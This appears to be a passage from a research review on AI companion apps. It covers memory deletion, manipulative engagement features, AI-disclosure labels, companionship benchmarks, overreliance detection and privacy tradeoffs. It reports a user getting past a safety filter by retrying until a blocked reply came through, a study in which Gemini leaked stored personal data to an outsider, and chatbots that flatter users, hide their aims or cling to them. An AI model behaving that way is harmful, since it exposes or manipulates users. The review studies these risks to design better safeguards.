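*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two users with unusual personal details that a chatbot was unlikely to guess, and mentioned those details in ordinary conversations. They then questioned each product before and after deleting everything. Deletion greatly reduced what the products revealed, but all five still disclosed something. The memories that users could see also contained about 20% less than the products had stored, so someone who deleted every visible entry would miss some. Two invented users are too few to rank the products, but the results show that deletion can leave information behind.

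Users can also create memories by accident. When the researchers pasted in text that happened to contain a word such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more.

Memories are easier to delete if the provider keeps them separate from training data. Assistants usually store memories as text and add it to later prompts, as *PersistBench* (2026) describes, so the provider can erase them without retraining the model.

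| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Leaks, court orders and sales that reach old chats | Recent chats, and summaries the software has already written |
| Complete deletion | Later use of chats the user has withdrawn | Models already trained on them, and copies held elsewhere |
| Keeping memory out of training | Chats becoming part of a model | The memory itself, which staff, hackers and courts can still reach |
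| Running the model on the phone | The provider reading or selling the chats | Chats on an unlocked phone, and usage logs if the app still sends them |

A provider could delete transcripts quickly and still let the companion remember important facts. For example, it could delete the hospital worker's transcript after a month but keep a note that Dan has moved out. But that fact may be the most sensitive one in the transcript. Running everything on her phone protects her privacy better, though a phone can only run a fairly small model, and she could lose the companion if she loses the phone. Ueno's research companion compromises by keeping the user's voice on the phone but sending every word to the server.

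Some security measures also discourage people from using a chatbot when they most want to talk. Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study recognised that an extra login check would protect them, but were less willing to use the chatbot because of it. The paper also cites earlier research in which people disclosed more when they had more control over their data. If a delete button has the same effect, one that only partly works could leave users worse off than having no button.

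### Farewells, rewards and breaks

Plain farewells are the least burdensome safeguard against manipulation, and Flourish's record shows that a companion can use them consistently. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends making it easy to leave and avoiding jealousy, neediness and simulated distress. The main drawback is for the company, which loses some messages.

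People may still become attached to a companion that doesn't try to stop them from leaving. Participants in *PAIR* (2026), a study of an emotional support companion, were reluctant to finish and said they missed it. The paper recommends planning a deliberate ending. A company could also do this before it closes an app.

The case for removing levels, coins and daily gifts is mostly indirect. Nomi has no levels or shop, but that doesn't show how much less people would use Replika without them. A company removing these features also has to avoid changing the companion's character in the process. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion before an update made it colder. The user knew it was software but felt rejected and grieved for it. Companies can remove a points system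 without changing the companion's personality, so this risk is a reason to remove rewards carefully rather than to keep them.

The evidence on break prompts comes from other kinds of app. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with 280 people in which software made them wait briefly before an app opened and offered them the option not to open it. People opened the apps 57% less over six weeks. In another study it describes, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of short-video apps, warns that people may learn to ignore fixed prompts.

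The reminders that several laws require after two or three hours are therefore probably a weak design. Someone who opens her companion ten times a day, for twenty minutes each time, might never see one. A wait before the app opens would affect her, but it would also delay a person in distress at four in the morning. Letting users choose when the wait applies would reduce that problem, although the people who most need a break may not choose any hours.

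### Do reminders that a companion is not human help?

Reminding people that a chatbot is AI does little to reduce its influence if they already know. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were just as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to make amends.

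In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a warning that worked. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with the same persuasive chatbot, randomly assigning each person to one of three versions of the chat.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying it was AI | 13.1 points |
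| The AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The third version quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim. People who saw this version did not leave sooner, but they argued back more.

The two studies suggest that a warning works better when it reveals a specific purpose than when it describes a general tendency. The subject may matter too, because people can probably discount an argument about policy more easily than a comforting opinion about themselves. A companion app could reveal a specific purpose by showing users any instruction to promote a subscription just before the character mentions one. But if training made the companion clingy, there may be no such instruction to show.

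Neither experiment tested whether reminders reduce attachment or upset lonely people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone, and in extreme cases contribute to suicidal thoughts. They also suggest that reminders could deepen attachment, since people confide in chatbots partly because software will not judge them.

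The second argument is less convincing than the first. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that introducing a chatbot as human modestly increased disclosure, even among people who knew they were talking to software. This makes it less likely that reminding users a chatbot is artificial would increase disclosure, though a reminder in the middle of a long relationship could work differently. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a more hopeful team that thinks reminders could help, although building relationships with people reduced dependence most among users who had become attached.

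Disclosing that a companion is an AI when the user asks is easier to defend, because the user chooses the moment. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that adding the instruction "Always disclose you are AI when asked" does not make every model comply. Longer persona descriptions also made models less likely to disclose, even when the descriptions did not address the question. A fixed notice in the app's menu would not depend on the model, and nobody would have to see it during a crisis.

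### Testing companions before release

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, a test of how models respond to people seeking companionship, identified 31 kinds of user behaviour, mostly from 53 Reddit posts. These include naming the AI, grieving and preferring it to people. Three language models wrote 368 messages expressing these behaviours. Another model then rated each reply as low, medium or high on two sets of traits:

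- **Encouraging companionship:** agreeing too readily, claiming human qualities, trying to keep the user talking, and suggesting that AI is better than people.
- **Keeping boundaries:** pointing the user to other people, admitting that it cannot replace a professional, explaining its limits as software, and declining a human role.

An AI companion can respond warmly and still encourage a user's relationships with other people. When a user wrote that the AI was the only one who truly understood her, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it was glad to help and encouraged her to nurture her human relationships. Gemma 3 replied that her message brightened its day "in a manner of speaking" and asked what was on her mind.

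All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they kept boundaries. Gemma 3 did this most and Phi-4 least. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. That describes Claude and Gemma better than o3-mini, which kept more boundaries than Claude with vulnerable users. The models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but developers can still run the test.

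A low companionship score on INTIMA is not necessarily good. The benchmark rates referring an anxious person to a professional above telling her that her feelings are valid, although feeling heard is a large part of what relieves loneliness. A cold chatbot that recommended a therapist in every reply could do very well. INTIMA is more useful for finding particular faults, such as a chatbot telling a user that she does not need other people.

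INTIMA also tests only one reply to one message. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies to equally personal messages after different conversations. The replies varied with how much the simulated user had already confided, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. Most of these differences remained, though smaller, after four turns of lighter talk. A model could therefore pass INTIMA and still behave differently after a user has confided in it at length.

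Kwok and colleagues also compared models with human supporters. For several behaviours, the two differed most consistently when the person receiving support moved away from an intimate subject. Tests should therefore include people who have said as much as they want to and would like to talk about something else.

Users can also ask for another reply. One companion user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described pressing "retry" until a blocked request went through on the fifth attempt. Suppose a filter blocks a harmful reply 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent:

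chance of at least one harmful reply in five attempts = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A test that records only the first attempt would put the risk at 20%.

### Detecting overreliance in real conversations

Tests before release cannot show which users later come to depend on a companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dependence in 114 conversations, excluding pure role-play, that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. Annotators marked messages for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm, from sadness to loss of trust in other people.

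At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of those messages. Harm linked to the AI appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5%.

The researchers then tested whether three open language models could find the behaviours. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) and recall (the share of real cases found):

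F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Behaviour | Conversations containing it | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing one's private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge emotional matters | 13 | 0.93 |
| Treating it as uniquely able to meet one's needs | 5 | 0.96 |
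| Not needing to talk to others | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0 |

The models met the researchers' standard for detecting 12 of the 14 behaviours. They missed every case of the last two in the table, which are among the most worrying, but there were only six such cases.

These scores would be lower in a real app. Dependence for comfort appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages but made up 20% of each test set. If precision and recall were both 0.78 in the tests, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the other messages. At the 1.4% rate, only about one flag in six would be correct. The true share could be higher, because half of the other messages in the tests were deliberately difficult. But the models could read up to five turns after the message they were judging, which a live system could do only by waiting.

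The behaviours also cover a lot of ordinary use. People share their private lives with a companion because that is what it is for. One of the 14 labels, "feel less alone", is also the main benefit. Some of the link with harm comes from the definitions, since the list of harms includes dependency and attachment. The paper says that no single behaviour proves overreliance and recommends looking for patterns that recur and combine.

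Nguyen and colleagues propose that stronger interventions should require stronger evidence. If a user keeps asking her companion to judge her relationships, it could first ask what she thinks, or offer several possibilities. Either response would do little harm if the concern were mistaken. Locking her account or alerting her family would need far stronger evidence than a detector can provide. Wording matters too. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that some users experience scripted refusals and automatic helpline messages as rejection.

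### What improves cultural competence?

Asking users what they want should help. In a test by Varadarajan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini adjusted their advice far more often when the researchers stated a user's norms than when the models had to infer them, but even then they ignored most of the norms. A real user's answers would be less complete, so asking would probably help less than it did in the test.

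Cultural prompting works better when the prompt includes details than when it only assigns the model a cultural role. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the best model improved far more when the prompt also included counselling guidelines and cues from the user's own post. A companion could get some of those cues by asking the woman with the job offer what would happen if she refused her father.

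Local data has produced a modest gain. Pang and colleagues combined a multilingual model with software trained to recognise emotion separately in English and Japanese. Its score for deciding when to validate someone's feelings, averaged over "yes" and "no" cases, rose from 59.0 to 63.7 out of 100. It also recommended validation more selectively. But on 100 Japanese messages that native speakers had checked, it scored 57.0, below a simpler model's 61.8. Part of the Japanese training data was machine-translated from English, so that part may not reflect Japanese culture.

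Designing a product with the people it serves can reveal needs that developers would miss. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, patients and psychologists helped design a chatbot for people awaiting eating disorder treatment. Patients wanted it to explain at the start that it would alert other services if it identified a risk. The patients shared an illness rather than a culture, and the study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much the same method would improve cultural fit. Still, it suggests that it would be useful to ask any community whom a companion should contact in an emergency and whom it should never contact.

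### When one safeguard undermines another

Detecting dependence requires analysing the intimate conversations that privacy safeguards are meant to protect, and a company could use the results to find the customers least able to leave. One way to reduce the risk is to run the detector on the user's phone, store a count of recurring patterns instead of quotations, delete the count after a few weeks and show any warning to the user first. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own computers to protect participants, but a phone may not be powerful enough for models of that size. Designers must also decide whether the detector can contact someone in an emergency, which could bring help but might expose the user by mistake.

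Age checks have a similar drawback, because a company that inspects passports to protect children also collects adults' passports. A separate checking service or the phone's operating system could instead tell the app only whether the user is over 18. The app could store that answer with each message when the user writes it, so the company could later identify what she wrote as a child without knowing her date of birth. These checks would not stop a child from using a parent's unlocked phone, and adults without documents would still need another way to prove their age. The checking service might also learn who uses companion apps, unless its design prevents that.

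Cultural adaptation needs facts about a user's background, which advertisers, scammers or a hostile government could also use. A companion can avoid some of this risk by recording what the user wants instead of who she is. For the woman with the job offer, "wants to refuse her father gently" is more useful than her nationality or religion, and the app could delete the note once she has decided. She should be able to read and correct the note, and the software should not have access to it during unrelated tasks, because it could leak. Jarin and colleagues got Gemini to reveal stored personal details in emails to an outsider, with a leakage rate of 31.9%.

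Preferences still give clues to a person's background. A request for halal recipes suggests a religion, even if the app never asks about it. Collecting less data therefore has to be combined with a ban on using such clues for advertising. Outsiders would need access to the company's advertising systems to check that it complies.
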